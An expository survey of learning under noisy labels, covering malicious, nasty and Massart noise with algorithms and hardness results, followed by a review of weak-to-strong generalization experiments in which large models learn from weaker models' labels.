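ERM is the best student with fixed answers for all three kinds of noise, so a student needs to know which kind it faces only if it tosses coins. Suppose one message makes up 600 of 1,000 examples, with 400 copies labeled "complaint" and 200 labeled "not a complaint". If the noise is malicious at a rate of 20 percent, the 200 may all be fakes. The message is then half of the real mail, and the student must answer "complaint" at least 75 percent of the time to stay within its 12.5 percent limit. If the labels are adversarial at a rate of 40 percent, the 400 may all be wrong. The message is then 60 percent of the mail, and the student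 can answer "complaint" at most 67 percent of the time to keep its error within 40 percent. Blanc uses this conflict to prove that no single student is optimal for both. A student that can't tell which model applies could use the strategy for malicious noise, which guarantees an error of at most 3η/2 under adversarial labels, compared with 2η for ERM.

Fixed answers are a real disadvantage only when there are heavy points, which here are common messages. If no single message is common, the student can toss a coin in advance for each possible message and reuse the result whenever that message appears. Good and bad luck on different messages will then nearly cancel out. By Hoeffding's inequality, if no message makes up more than 0.01 percent of the mail, this adds at most about 1.5 percentage points to the error, with 99 percent confidence. If one message makes up a quarter of the mail, a single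 unlucky toss can add 12.5 points.

### From malicious to nasty noise in a reasonable time

The floors are the lowest errors a student can guarantee with unlimited computing time or an ERM oracle, but for many classes a real student has neither. Blanc and colleagues asked whether an efficient algorithm that tolerates malicious noise can be turned into one that tolerates nasty noise.

If the algorithm works for every distribution, it can. When a nasty adversary removes some of the mail from the sample, the remaining honest examples look like an ordinary sample from a different distribution. The examples it adds are then just malicious noise. The algorithm has some error ε on that other distribution, which accounts for 1 − η of the real mail. It may be wrong about everything the adversary removed, so its total error is at most about

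ε(1 − η) + η.

With ε = 12.5 percent and η = 20 percent, this gives 30 percent, the lowest error a student can guarantee under nasty noise. Blanc and colleagues left open whether a better conversion could add only η/2, and Blanc's lower bound of 3η/2 later ruled that out.

The full proof must also handle an adversary that sees the whole sample before acting. It uses a 2025 theorem by Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant showing that, in a broad sense, this foresight doesn't make an adversary more powerful. But using the theorem greatly increases the number of examples needed for high confidence. Without noise, a student can gain confidence with few extra examples by training on several separate parts of the data and testing the results on another part. Blanc and colleagues showed that this can fail under nasty noise because the adversary can coordinate its changes across all the parts, so they had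 to find another method.

Kearns and Li's general method, which runs an ordinary algorithm many times and keeps the best hypothesis, therefore has a counterpart for nasty noise.

For a fixed distribution, the conversion can fail completely, because removing examples changes the distribution and the algorithm may work only on the original one. Blanc and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, the gap between the malicious and nasty noise rates that an efficient student can tolerate has no limit. For any number r, such as 1,000, they constructed a concept class with this gap. When all inputs are equally likely, an efficient student can learn the class to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient student can reach even 51 percent accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

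Each rule in the class has a secret key. On some inputs, the labels are the bits of a codeword, each repeated many times, and a student can recover the key from that codeword. On the others, the labels come from a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. The codewords are almost entirely zeros.

A nasty adversary can change every 1 in the codeword to 0 by corrupting only a small share of the examples. The student then sees only zeros, whatever the key was, and the other labels look random. A malicious adversary can't remove the honest copies of a bit. It can only add copies that contradict them, so the student can tell which bits were attacked and treat them as missing. The code lets a student that knows which bits are missing narrow the key down to a short list, then test each candidate on the pseudorandom labels.

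This is consistent with the floor of η for a known distribution, because a student with unlimited time could try every key. It also leaves open Blanc's problem about an ERM oracle, because the oracle would in effect search the keys for the student.

The gap is much smaller for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that their output doesn't change if someone adds two copies of a message with opposite labels. Against such an algorithm, a malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one by adding two examples for each one the nasty adversary would replace, one to cancel the honest example and one to take its place. So if an efficient algorithm of this kind tolerates malicious noise at rate η, some efficient algorithm tolerates nasty noise on the same distribution at any rate below η/2. Blanc and colleagues showed that this factor of two is the best possible, again assuming one-way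 functions exist. The student that recovers the secret key escapes this limit because it uses the contradictions to detect where the adversary has interfered.

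## Massart noise, 1988 to 2026: learnable in principle, hard to learn efficiently

Random classification noise has the same rate on every input, while adversarial noise allows a labeler who is always wrong about sarcasm. Sloan first presented a model in between at a conference in 1988, and he studied it in his doctoral thesis, *Computational Learning Theory* (1989).

Sloan's malicious misclassification noise is malicious noise in which the adversary can change labels but not inputs. The adversary controls each label independently with probability η, and can flip the labels it controls or leave them alone. This model covers a labeler who gets borderline cases wrong more often than obvious ones.

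Under Massart noise, the error rate η(x) varies with the input but never exceeds η. This model has no adversary, but it describes the same data as Sloan's model, which has one. Suppose the employee is wrong about 5 percent of easy messages and 20 percent of hard ones. An adversary that controls one label in five can produce these errors by reversing all the hard labels it controls and a quarter of the easy ones. In general, it reverses the labels it controls on input x with probability η(x)/η, which is at most 1. Conversely, if an adversary reverses those labels with probability q(x), the input x gets a wrong label with probability η · q(x), which is at most η. Sloan's adversary may also base its choices on earlier examples. No fixed function η(x) can describe that, but his main theorem covers this case too.

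In *Risk bounds for statistical learning* (2006), Massart and Nédélec reached the same condition from statistics, requiring the probability that an input gets the label 1 to be at least a fixed distance from 1/2. Computer scientists later named the noise after Massart, although Vladimir Vapnik had considered a very similar model in 1982.

### Why enough data is still enough

Under Massart noise, OPT is the labeler's true error as well as the target's disagreement. Since η(x) never exceeds η, the identity that connects disagreement with true error gives

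disagreement(h) − OPT ≥ (1 − 2η) · err(h).

The target therefore still fits the labels best, and with enough data ERM brings the student's true error as close to zero as the company likes.

Sloan showed that learning under Massart noise takes no more data than learning under random noise at the constant rate η. Suppose chance has reversed a fifth of the labels in a sample, and the target still disagrees with fewer labels than any bad rule does. This remains true whichever reversed labels an adversary restores, because each restoration lowers the target's count of disagreements by one, while a bad rule's count falls by at most one and may rise.

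Angluin and Laird's bound of 60,600 messages for the company's conjunctions and the sharper bound of 2,660 therefore still hold when 20 percent is only the highest error rate on any message. Suppose the employee is wrong on 5 percent of the mail overall but on 30 percent of the hardest messages. By the sharper bound, 6,370 of her labels are enough, with 99 percent confidence, to train a student more accurate than she is.

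Massart and Nédélec worked out how fast the error falls for infinite classes. With m examples, ERM's disagreement exceeds OPT by an average of at most about

d / (m · (1 − 2η)),

up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, once m is large enough that 1 − 2η exceeds √(d/m). Dividing by 1 − 2η again turns this into a bound on true error. To get the true error down to ε, ERM therefore needs on the order of d/(ε(1 − 2η)²) examples, as it does with random noise. Apart from the logarithmic factor, no student can do better in the worst case, and for some classes the logarithmic factor is necessary too.

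Earlier bounds for noisy labels shrank with the square root of the sample size m, so halving the excess disagreement took four times as much data. Massart and Nédélec noticed that the worst cases behind those bounds all had inputs with labels close to coin tosses. Without such inputs, doubling the data is enough to halve the excess disagreement, even when the labeler is wrong a quarter of the time.

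### Three decades without an efficient algorithm

Finding the best-fitting conjunction takes too long when there are many features, and the faster methods that handle random noise stop working when the noise rate varies.

Angluin and Laird's efficient student, for example, tests one condition at a time. Suppose the employee labels 15 percent of the messages without a thank-you as complaints, and the student knows only that the employee's error rate never exceeds 20 percent. The target may require a thank-you, in which case all of those labels are mistakes. Or it may not, and nearly 19 percent of these messages are complaints, of which the employee missed one in five. If the error rate were constant and known, the percentage would show which explanation is right, but here it fits both. Kearns's method for answering statistical queries from noisy labels has the same weakness, because it subtracts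 a single noise rate from every percentage.

Sloan did state in his thesis that an efficient algorithm of Angluin and Laird's could be strengthened to handle the new model. It learns rules that join short conjunctions with "or". In a one-page note, Sloan (1992), in *Corrigendum to Types of Noise in Data for Concept Learning*, withdrew an efficient algorithm for these rules and called the question open. (The note's abstract refers to "attribute" noise, apparently by mistake.)

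The question stayed open even for disjunctions, which are rules under which a message is a complaint if it has at least one feature from some list. Edith Cohen raised it again in 1997 for a larger class, and Avrim Blum highlighted a very modest version in a 2003 tutorial. If the labels of an unknown disjunction have at most 1 percent Massart noise, can an efficient student find a rule that disagrees with at most 49 percent of them? Random guessing disagrees with 50 percent, and no efficient way to improve on that was known for another 16 years.

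### The 2019 algorithm for halfspaces

Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos answered Blum's question in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019). They gave an efficient algorithm for learning halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold and include all disjunctions and conjunctions. For any distribution of inputs, the algorithm finds a hypothesis that disagrees with the labels at a rate of at most η + ε, which is just over 1 percent in Blum's example.

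We can build the threshold into the weights, so that a message is a complaint if its score w · x is positive. The algorithm is simplest when the scores have a margin γ. This means that if we scale the inputs and the correct weights w* to length at most 1, every message's correct score w* · x is at least γ away from zero.

The number of disagreements is hard to minimize, so a natural way to find good weights is to minimize a convex penalty instead. Such a penalty has no false valleys, so a computer can minimize it by repeatedly moving downhill. This works with random noise and a margin, but Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos proved that, for every convex penalty, there are cases with Massart noise and a margin where the weights that minimize the penalty are no better than guessing.

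They still used a convex penalty, but relied on its result only for part of the mail. If the weights w disagree with the label of x with probability err(w, x), the average penalty is

L(w) = E[(err(w, x) − λ) · |w · x|], with λ = η + ε.

Messages on which w has an error rate below λ lower the penalty, and the others raise it. Messages with scores farther from zero count for more. The correct weights w* disagree with each label with probability η(x), which is at least ε below λ, so L(w*) is at most −γε. The student can therefore find weights with a negative penalty by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce it.

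These weights may still be poor overall. Take η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, so λ = 0.31, and suppose the student's first weights do as follows:

| Distance of the score from zero | Share of the mail | Disagreement with the labels | Contribution to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 10% | −0.0378 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 30% | −0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 60% | +0.0145 |

The penalty adds up to −0.0242, although the weights disagree with 41 percent of the labels. Most disagreements are on messages with scores near zero, which hardly affect the penalty. The weights do well on the fifth of the mail with the most extreme scores.

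Some such group always exists when the penalty is negative. Draw a cutoff T at random between 0 and 1. The chance that a message's score is at least T away from zero is exactly |w · x|. The penalty is therefore an average over cutoffs, in which each cutoff contributes

E[(err(w, x) − λ) · 1{|w · x| ≥ T}].

If the average is negative, at least one cutoff contributes a negative amount. Beyond that cutoff, the weights' predictions differ from the labels on less than a fraction λ of the messages. A slightly longer argument shows that some such group contains at least a fraction |L(w)|/(2λ) of the mail.

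The student looks for a cutoff with the lowest disagreement rate, considering only groups that aren't too small. It keeps its answers for the messages beyond that cutoff, sets those messages aside, and finds new weights for the rest. In the example, it would keep its first answers for a fifth of the mail and start again on the rest. It stops when less than a share ε of the mail remains.

Starting again works because the Massart condition applies to each message separately, so the labeler's error rate on every remaining message is still at most η, whichever messages the student has set aside. An agnostic labeler with the same average error offers no such guarantee, because nearly all her mistakes could be in the messages that remain.

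The final hypothesis is a list of halfspaces with cutoffs, and the student classifies a new message with the first halfspace whose cutoff the message passes. The student needs about 1/(γε) rounds and about 1/(γ³ε⁵) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Without a margin, the student first removes extreme inputs and rescales the others, so that a reasonable share of the data lies well away from any possible dividing line. It then needs on the order of d³b³/ε⁵ examples, where d is the number of features and b the number of bits in each input. A later efficient algorithm outputs a single halfspace with the same guarantee on disagreement.

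*Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (2021) extended the result beyond halfspaces. According to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021), it gives an efficient booster that achieves disagreement η + ε for any concept class that has a weak learner. When the noise is uniform, this brings the true error close to zero, which is below Kalai and Servedio's barrier for boosting. The new booster must therefore require more of its weak learner than Kalai and Servedio's did.

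### What the guarantee says about true error

The student's disagreement exceeds OPT by at least (1 − 2η) · err(h). If its disagreement is at most η + ε, then

err(h) ≤ (η + ε − OPT)/(1 − 2η).

If η = 0.3 and the labeler is wrong 30 percent of the time on every message, OPT is also 0.3 and the bound is ε/0.4. The student's true error then goes to zero as ε does, so the student easily beats the labeler.

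If she is wrong on 30 percent of the hardest messages but on only 5 percent of the mail overall, the bound is about 0.25/0.4, or 63 percent, which is worse than guessing. The bound used earlier for adversarial labels, which adds the labeler's error to the student's disagreement, does better here:

err(h) ≤ η + ε + OPT.

This gives about 35 percent, and the student's error can be that high. If a sixth of the mail has a noise rate of 30 percent and the rest has none, OPT is 5 percent. A student that misclassifies all of the noisy sixth and another 18.3 percent of the mail disagrees with 30 percent of the labels, but its true error is 35 percent, seven times the labeler's. A student with 30 percent disagreement would have a true error of 25 percent even if it made all its mistakes on the clean mail.

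The table gives the smaller of the two bounds for η = 0.3, with ε close to zero.

| Labeler's true error (OPT) | Student's guaranteed true error | Does the guarantee beat the labeler? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | Yes |
| 25% | 12.5% | Yes |
| 20% | 25% | No |
| 10% | 40% | No |
| 5% | 35% | No |

The guarantee beats the labeler only if OPT is greater than η/(2(1 − η)), or 21.4 percent in this case, so her average error must be close to her worst. This is odd because a labeler who improves on the easy messages gives the student better data, yet the algorithm's guarantee stays at η + ε.

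The level η comes from the choice of λ. If λ were below η, the correct weights might have a positive penalty, and the student might find no weights with a negative one. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos found a small improvement when there is a margin and OPT is well below η. With γ = 0.1, η = 0.3 and OPT = 0.05, their proof guarantees a reduction in disagreement of about 0.004 percentage points. They also showed that no other convex penalty would get their approach much below η, and conjectured that no efficient algorithm could do much better.

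### The evidence that η is the limit

An early result from 2020 ruled out efficient statistical query algorithms that reach OPT + ε when OPT is close to 1/2. It left open whether a student could get within a constant factor of OPT, such as twice the labeler's error. Later in 2020, Diakonikolas and Kane published a first version of a much stronger result, which they improved in 2021. In the improved version, the inputs have m numerical features, and c and c′ are constants with 0 < c < 1 and 0 < c′ < 1 − c. For any η below 1/2 and any large enough m, no statistical query algorithm can guarantee a disagreement below a certain constant fraction of η if it uses at most

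exp((log m)^(1+c))

queries, with tolerances no finer than one divided by that number. This holds even if

OPT = exp(−(log m)^c′).

The number of queries grows faster than any power of m, so the theorem covers every efficient algorithm of this kind.

Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, removed the constant fraction. For any η up to and including 1/2, no algorithm that makes polynomially many statistical queries, with tolerances no finer than one over a polynomial, can guarantee a disagreement below η. This holds even when OPT is as small as 2^(−(log m)^c) for a constant c below 1, and when the labeler's error rate on each input is either 0 or exactly η. The 2019 algorithm can work with statistical queries alone, so its guarantee is the best possible for algorithms of that type.

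With m = 1,000,000, c = 0.9 and logarithms to base 2, the formula gives an OPT of about 1 in 28,000. The theorem applies only when m is large enough, and nobody has worked out whether a million is. If it is, a labeler could be right on more than 99.99 percent of inputs, yet with η = 0.3 no efficient statistical query student could guarantee to agree with even 71 percent of her labels. The student's disagreement with those labels is at most err(h) + OPT, so its true error can't be guaranteed below η − OPT either, which is almost 30 percent.

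In the proof, each input is a point in a space with relatively few dimensions, and only its position along one secret direction affects its label. For η = 0.3, 70 percent of the labels are "complaint" and 30 percent are "not a complaint". Along the secret direction, each group's positions have nearly the same average, spread and higher moments as an ordinary bell curve. In every other direction, both groups follow the bell curve exactly. A student using statistical queries with reasonable tolerances therefore can't find the secret direction.

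Along that direction, however, nearly all the non-complaints lie in narrow intervals that contain no complaints. The target labels everything inside these intervals "not a complaint" and everything else "complaint". A few non-complaints fall outside the intervals, but at any point there they make up at most 30 percent of the labels, so they count as Massart noise. The student can always answer "complaint", which disagrees with 30 percent of the labels. It would have to find the secret direction to do better.

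A rule with many intervals isn't a halfspace in the original coordinates, but we can describe it by the sign of a polynomial, which is a weighted sum of products of those coordinates. If we make each product a feature, the rule becomes a halfspace in the new features, and m is the number of these features.

The hardness theorems couldn't hold for a much smaller OPT. Nasser and Tiegel point out that the problem becomes easy when OPT is of order (log m)/m, because part of the sample is then large enough to learn from and probably contains no wrong labels. Kearns and Li had used the same idea for malicious errors.

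Statistical query bounds don't cover every efficient algorithm, as Gaussian elimination shows for parities with correct labels. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) extended the evidence to all polynomial-time algorithms, under the assumption that a problem from cryptography called Learning with Errors is hard. The problem resembles noisy parity, but with arithmetic modulo a larger number q. Each example contains a list of n random numbers and one additional number. Either the additional number is always a weighted sum of the list, with secret weights and a small random error, or it is always completely random. The task is to tell which kind of data one has. The assumption is that no algorithm can do this in time 2^(n^a) for any constant a below 1.

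If the assumption is true, then for any constant ζ above zero, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a disagreement below a certain constant fraction of η. This holds even when η is a small constant and OPT is at most 2^(−(log m)^(1−ζ)). It also holds whatever form the student's hypothesis takes, so allowing lists or majorities of halfspaces doesn't help.

The proof converts one problem into the other by discarding most of the examples and rewriting the rest. The new labels follow a halfspace with Massart noise if the original data contained a secret, and are almost independent of the inputs if the data was random. Someone with a good enough student could train it on the new examples and measure how often it disagrees with the labels on fresh ones. A low rate would show that the original data contained a secret.

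| Year | Algorithms covered | Disagreement they can't guarantee | How small OPT may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Statistical query | 1/polylog(m), a level that slowly falls to zero as m grows | 2^(−(log m)^c) |
| 2021 | Statistical query | Below a constant fraction of η | exp(−(log m)^c′) |
| 2022 | Statistical query | Below η | 2^(−(log m)^c) |
| 2022 | All polynomial-time, if Learning with Errors is hard | Below a constant fraction of η | 2^(−(log m)^(1−ζ)) |

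The Massart condition helps efficient students somewhat. With adversarial labels, similar evidence suggests that they can't learn halfspaces noticeably better than by guessing at random, even when OPT is tiny. Bounding the label error rate of every input by η lowers the error they can reach from about 50 percent to η. This advantage disappears as η approaches 1/2, and Nasser and Tiegel showed that at η = 1/2, learning halfspaces with Massart noise is as hard for statistical query algorithms as learning them with adversarial labels. They showed the same for a broad range of Tsybakov noise, where some error rates may approach 1/2.

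All these results describe the worst case over input distributions for students that must handle many features. They don't affect the company with 20 features, which can still search every conjunction.

### What assumptions about the inputs buy

The hard examples need very unusual inputs, in which all m features are products of a much smaller number of coordinates and so depend rigidly on one another. If the inputs instead follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which is a bell curve in every direction, an efficient student can do much better.

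*Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that an algorithm from 2020 reaches disagreement OPT + ε in time polynomial in d/ε if the threshold is zero, so that both labels are equally common under the target. Here d is again the number of features. By the first bound on true error, the student's error is then at most ε/(1 − 2η), so the student can beat any labeler who makes a noticeable number of mistakes, however much her error rate varies.

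For other thresholds, the best known running time is d^O(log(1/ε)), so each tenfold reduction in ε multiplies the time by a fixed power of d. A matching lower bound shows that statistical query algorithms can't avoid this growth. The difficulty comes from targets for which one label is rare. If the rarer label makes up a share γ of the inputs, the exponent grows with the smaller of log(1/γ) and log(1/ε), so it stays constant when both labels are reasonably common.

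*A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) also uses a margin to reduce the number of examples an efficient student needs. It does not reduce the disagreement the student ends up with. Under the 2019 penalty, messages with scores near zero count very little. The new algorithm corrects this in each round by dividing a message's penalty by the size of its score under the previous round's weights, with a minimum divisor so that no message counts too much. The student can then work on all the mail at once, without setting parts of it aside and estimating error rates on small remainders.

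Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of examples for a margin of γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 are:

| Method | Examples needed | For γ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 | Disagreement guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 algorithm | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | 10 trillion | η + ε |
| Best efficient method before the new one | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 10 billion | η + ε |
| New algorithm | 1/(γ²ε²) | 1 million | η + ε |
| Unlimited computing time | 1/(γ²ε) | 10,000 | OPT + ε |

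Lower bounds for statistical query algorithms suggest that efficient students can't avoid the factor 1/ε², even with random noise.

Yes-or-no features aren't Gaussian, so a company that ran a Gaussian algorithm on them would get a hypothesis with no guarantee and no warning. Testable learning, introduced in 2023, adds a warning by letting the algorithm reject the data. If the algorithm accepts, it outputs a hypothesis with a certificate that its disagreement is within ε of the best halfspace's. The certificate must be correct for any data, apart from a small chance of failure. If the inputs are Gaussian and the noise is Massart, the algorithm must accept with high probability.

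Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues gave the first such algorithm for halfspaces with any threshold. It runs an ordinary Gaussian learner to get a candidate halfspace h, then checks whether some other halfspace could fit the labels much better. Comparing h with every other halfspace would take too long, so the algorithm cuts the inputs into thin slices parallel to h's boundary and runs three checks on each slice. First, the slice must contain about the share of inputs expected under a Gaussian. Second, the averages, spreads and other low-order moments of the inputs in the slice must be close to what a Gaussian would give. Third, the labels must agree with h sufficiently more often than they disagree, both over the whole slice and when the algorithm gives some parts of it more weight than others. The weights are squares of low-degree polynomials, which can approximate the region where any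 relevant halfspace disagrees with h.

The certificate requires a large number of examples, d raised to a power that grows as a polynomial in log(1/ε) and roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)². That last factor is about 6 at η = 0.3 and 100 at η = 0.45. A lower bound suggests that any efficient statistical query tester needs roughly this many examples as η approaches 1/2, even when both labels are about equally common. The paper, from February 2026, does not overturn the earlier hardness results and cites them as the reason for making assumptions about the inputs.

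The certificate also concerns disagreement with the labels, not true error. Suppose the labeler always applies the same slightly wrong halfspace. Her labels satisfy the Massart condition with a noise rate of zero, but relative to her halfspace rather than the correct one. If the inputs are Gaussian, the algorithm has to accept her labels, and it certifies a student that has learned her mistakes.

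## Weak models as labelers: experiments on the structure of errors, 2023 to 2026

When the labeler is a real AI model, nobody chooses the pattern of its errors, but researchers can measure how those errors affect a student trained on its labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) started this line of experiments at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

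Each experiment has three steps. The researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels, which makes it the labeler. The labeler then labels new examples, and a larger pretrained model, the student, trains on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to get a ceiling for what the student could have achieved. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three accuracies:

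PGR = (student − labeler) / (ceiling − labeler).

The PGR is above 0 if the student beats the labeler, and 1 if the student does as well as it would have with correct labels. In a side experiment with images, the labeler was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was right 56.6 percent of the time. A student built on a newer vision model was right 64.2 percent of the time when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent when trained on correct ones, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 0.42.

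Students beat their labelers in nearly every setting. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 labeled its training data. On data for ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

These results combine the effects of how often the labeler is wrong and where it is wrong. Burns and colleagues separated the two in an appendix by holding the labels' accuracy fixed and changing the kind of error.

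### Errors the student can reproduce

The first of these experiments used SciQ, a set of simple science questions, with linear probes as both labelers and students. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers a frozen model computes while processing a question and compares it with a threshold, so it is a halfspace with those numbers as its features. Burns and colleagues took all the features from one mid-sized model. They trained each labeler on 10,000 examples using only the first k features, then used it to label another 13,000 examples for students that could use more features. Such a student can reproduce the labeler exactly by giving the extra features zero weight.

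The students hardly improved on their labelers. They agreed with their labelers on far more questions than the labelers got right, so they must have been copying the labelers' errors. Agreement was below 100 percent, probably because the data was limited and the training method mildly penalized large weights.

For comparison, Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until the error rate matched the labelers'. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves.

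In a third version, the researchers randomly flipped some of the 300-feature probe's labels. The student was about as accurate as that probe, so it had removed the random errors but kept the probe's own.

| Source of the labels | Noise model | What the student approached |
|---|---|---|
| A probe with fewer features | Agnostic, with a fixed labeling function that the student can represent | The labeler's rule, with its errors |
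| Correct labels, some flipped at random | Random classification noise | A much more accurate rule |
| A probe's labels, some flipped at random | Agnostic; relative to the probe's rule, random classification noise | The probe's rule, with its errors |

The third case shows why it matters which rule's labels the noise corrupts. Suppose the probe is wrong on 20 percent of questions and random noise then flips 10 percent of its labels. The student's labels are wrong 26 percent of the time (0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.1). But on a question that the probe gets wrong, the label is wrong 90 percent of the time, which Massart noise does not allow. Angluin and Laird's argument still applies, but it leads the student to the probe's rule instead of the correct one. The student's true error is then about 20 percent, which is lower than the error rate of its labels but no better than the probe's.

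The experiments don't match the theory exactly, because the students used logistic regression, not ERM, and the correct rule is probably not a linear probe. On a group of the language tasks, probes trained on correct labels averaged 72 percent accuracy, while full fine-tuning reached 82 percent. So even with purely random errors, a probe could only approach the accuracy of the best probe. A student's limits can also keep it from learning a labeler's errors, as a mathematical example from Li and Cai shows. Two labelers each have an average squared error of 5, but the student's is 3 if it can't represent the largest part of its labeler's error and 6 if it can.

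### Six patterns of error at one error rate

Burns and colleagues then moved from probes to full fine-tuning on the language benchmarks. For each dataset they prepared several sets of labels, all with the same error rate as a particular weak model. The sets differed only in which labels were wrong:

| Pattern | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Weak model | Those the weak model actually gets wrong |
| Random | Randomly chosen ones |
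| Longest prompt | Those on the longest questions |
| Shortest prompt | Those on the shortest questions |
| Strong model unsure | Those on which the ceiling model is least confident |
| Strong model sure | Those on which the ceiling model is most confidently correct |

Only the second pattern is random classification noise. The other five tie each error to a particular question, so they are all agnostic labelers with the same error rate. The fifth puts its errors on hard questions, as Massart noise can, but it isn't Massart noise because the least certain questions always get the wrong label. Under Massart noise, even the hardest question gets the right label more often than not.

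The PGR and the course of training both varied widely with the pattern of errors. Students trained on the weak model's own labels often improved at the task first and started copying errors later. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students started copying them much sooner. That labeler resembles the employee who misses sarcasm, because one easily recognized feature predicts every mistake. Students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout.

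The sixth pattern comes closest to an adversary's, but it follows a rule fixed in advance. There are more than 10^200 ways to place 200 errors among 1,000 labels, and Burns and colleagues didn't search for the one that would hurt the student most. Their results show that the pattern matters a great deal, but not how badly a student could do with the worst pattern.

The worst-case limit for adversarial labels depends on two possible targets that explain the same labels. An experiment has only one target, which the researchers know, so even a search for the worst labels would not test that limit. A positive PGR therefore shows that the student's inductive bias, which comes largely from pretraining, suited that task.

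Burns and colleagues also made the labeler's answers trivial to copy by adding its opinion to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect". The labels contained the same errors as before, but the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 ± 0.003. The student could now fit every label perfectly by repeating the opinion in the prompt.

They tried to discourage copying with a confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers even when the labels contradict them. This loss had raised the PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks. With the opinion in the prompt, the PGR was only 0.046 ± 0.108, though the method still helped noticeably on several tasks.

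### Which errors students copy

Without such hints, students copied only some of the labeler's errors, and larger students copied fewer than smaller ones. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because a larger model can represent more rules and should therefore imitate better. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

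More training can undo this advantage. Burns and colleagues expect that a student with unlimited data would imitate its labeler perfectly and so have a PGR of zero. On the language tasks, stopping training when the student was most accurate raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. But finding that point requires correct labels, which the student isn't supposed to have.

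They also give reasons to doubt that large students will be as slow to copy human errors as they were to copy those of small models. Pretraining on human writing trains a model to predict what people think and say, presumably including their mistakes, but it did not train these students to predict the mistakes of small models. A future model may reproduce human errors as easily as it repeats an opinion written into the prompt.

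Their other main worry is that the pretraining data probably included correct human answers to similar questions. Knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to bring out with weak labels. The AlexNet experiment is some evidence against this, because the student's vision model was pretrained without classification labels.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures copying more directly, using 12 pairs of models on 15 of the same language tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1 percent before training to 82.5 percent after it. Their labelers averaged 79.2 percent, and students trained on correct labels averaged 86.3 percent.

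The most informative test questions are those the labeler got wrong and the ceiling model got right. The students answered 71.9 percent of these correctly and, since each question has two possible answers, repeated the labeler's error on the other 28.1 percent. On questions the labeler got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the students were right 42.2 percent of the time, so they also learned some things from the labeler that the ceiling model had not learned from correct labels.

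Students gained more on tasks where their initial errors overlapped less with the labeler's. The correlation between overlap and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between student and labeler. This correlation doesn't establish a cause, because there is no known way to make two models' errors less alike without also changing their abilities. Across 130 language models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, models may gain less from training on one another's labels.

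The overlap is greatest when a model labels data for itself. Some self-training methods ask a model the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. *SIMIT* (2026) describes how this failed on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about photographs. The model tended to wrongly call questions unanswerable, and "unanswerable" was the majority answer in 99.2 percent of the training steps. Asking again didn't correct the error because the model kept repeating it.

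SIMIT's own method has the model choose an answer first and then generate an image to fit it. This method produced wrong labels 12 percent of the time, compared with 33 to 38 percent for the self-training methods. Its wrong labels were also slightly less common on questions the model had initially failed than on the rest, whereas the other methods produced far more wrong labels on the failed questions. The model then corrected 14.4 percent of its initial mistakes, compared with 9.3 percent under the best alternative. Because the error rate and the placement of the errors both changed, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

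In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied labelers that had learned a misleading shortcut. In one of their four image datasets, the background usually matches the kind of bird, so a labeler can learn to rely on the background and fail on the exceptions. They varied the share of exceptions in the labeler's training data and, separately, in the images it labeled for the student.

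Students gained less as the two shares moved apart. When the labeler had seen few exceptions, giving the student a more balanced set of images reduced its gain, possibly because the added exceptions brought more wrong labels, all of which followed the background. The experiment did not hold the labels' overall error rate fixed, so it too cannot fully separate the effect of the error rate from that of the error pattern.

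### Real errors against random flips

The closest later counterpart to the SciQ experiment comes from medical imaging. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and captions, to label tissue samples as cancerous or not. It mislabeled 27.2 percent of them. The researchers compared students trained on 50,000 of its labels with students trained on 50,000 labels flipped at random at the same rate. All students also received a few correct labels from experts.

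They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a student scores a randomly chosen cancerous sample higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. With ten expert labels, the student reached 0.946 when trained on the randomly flipped labels but only 0.844 when trained on BiomedCLIP's, almost the same as BiomedCLIP's own 0.84.

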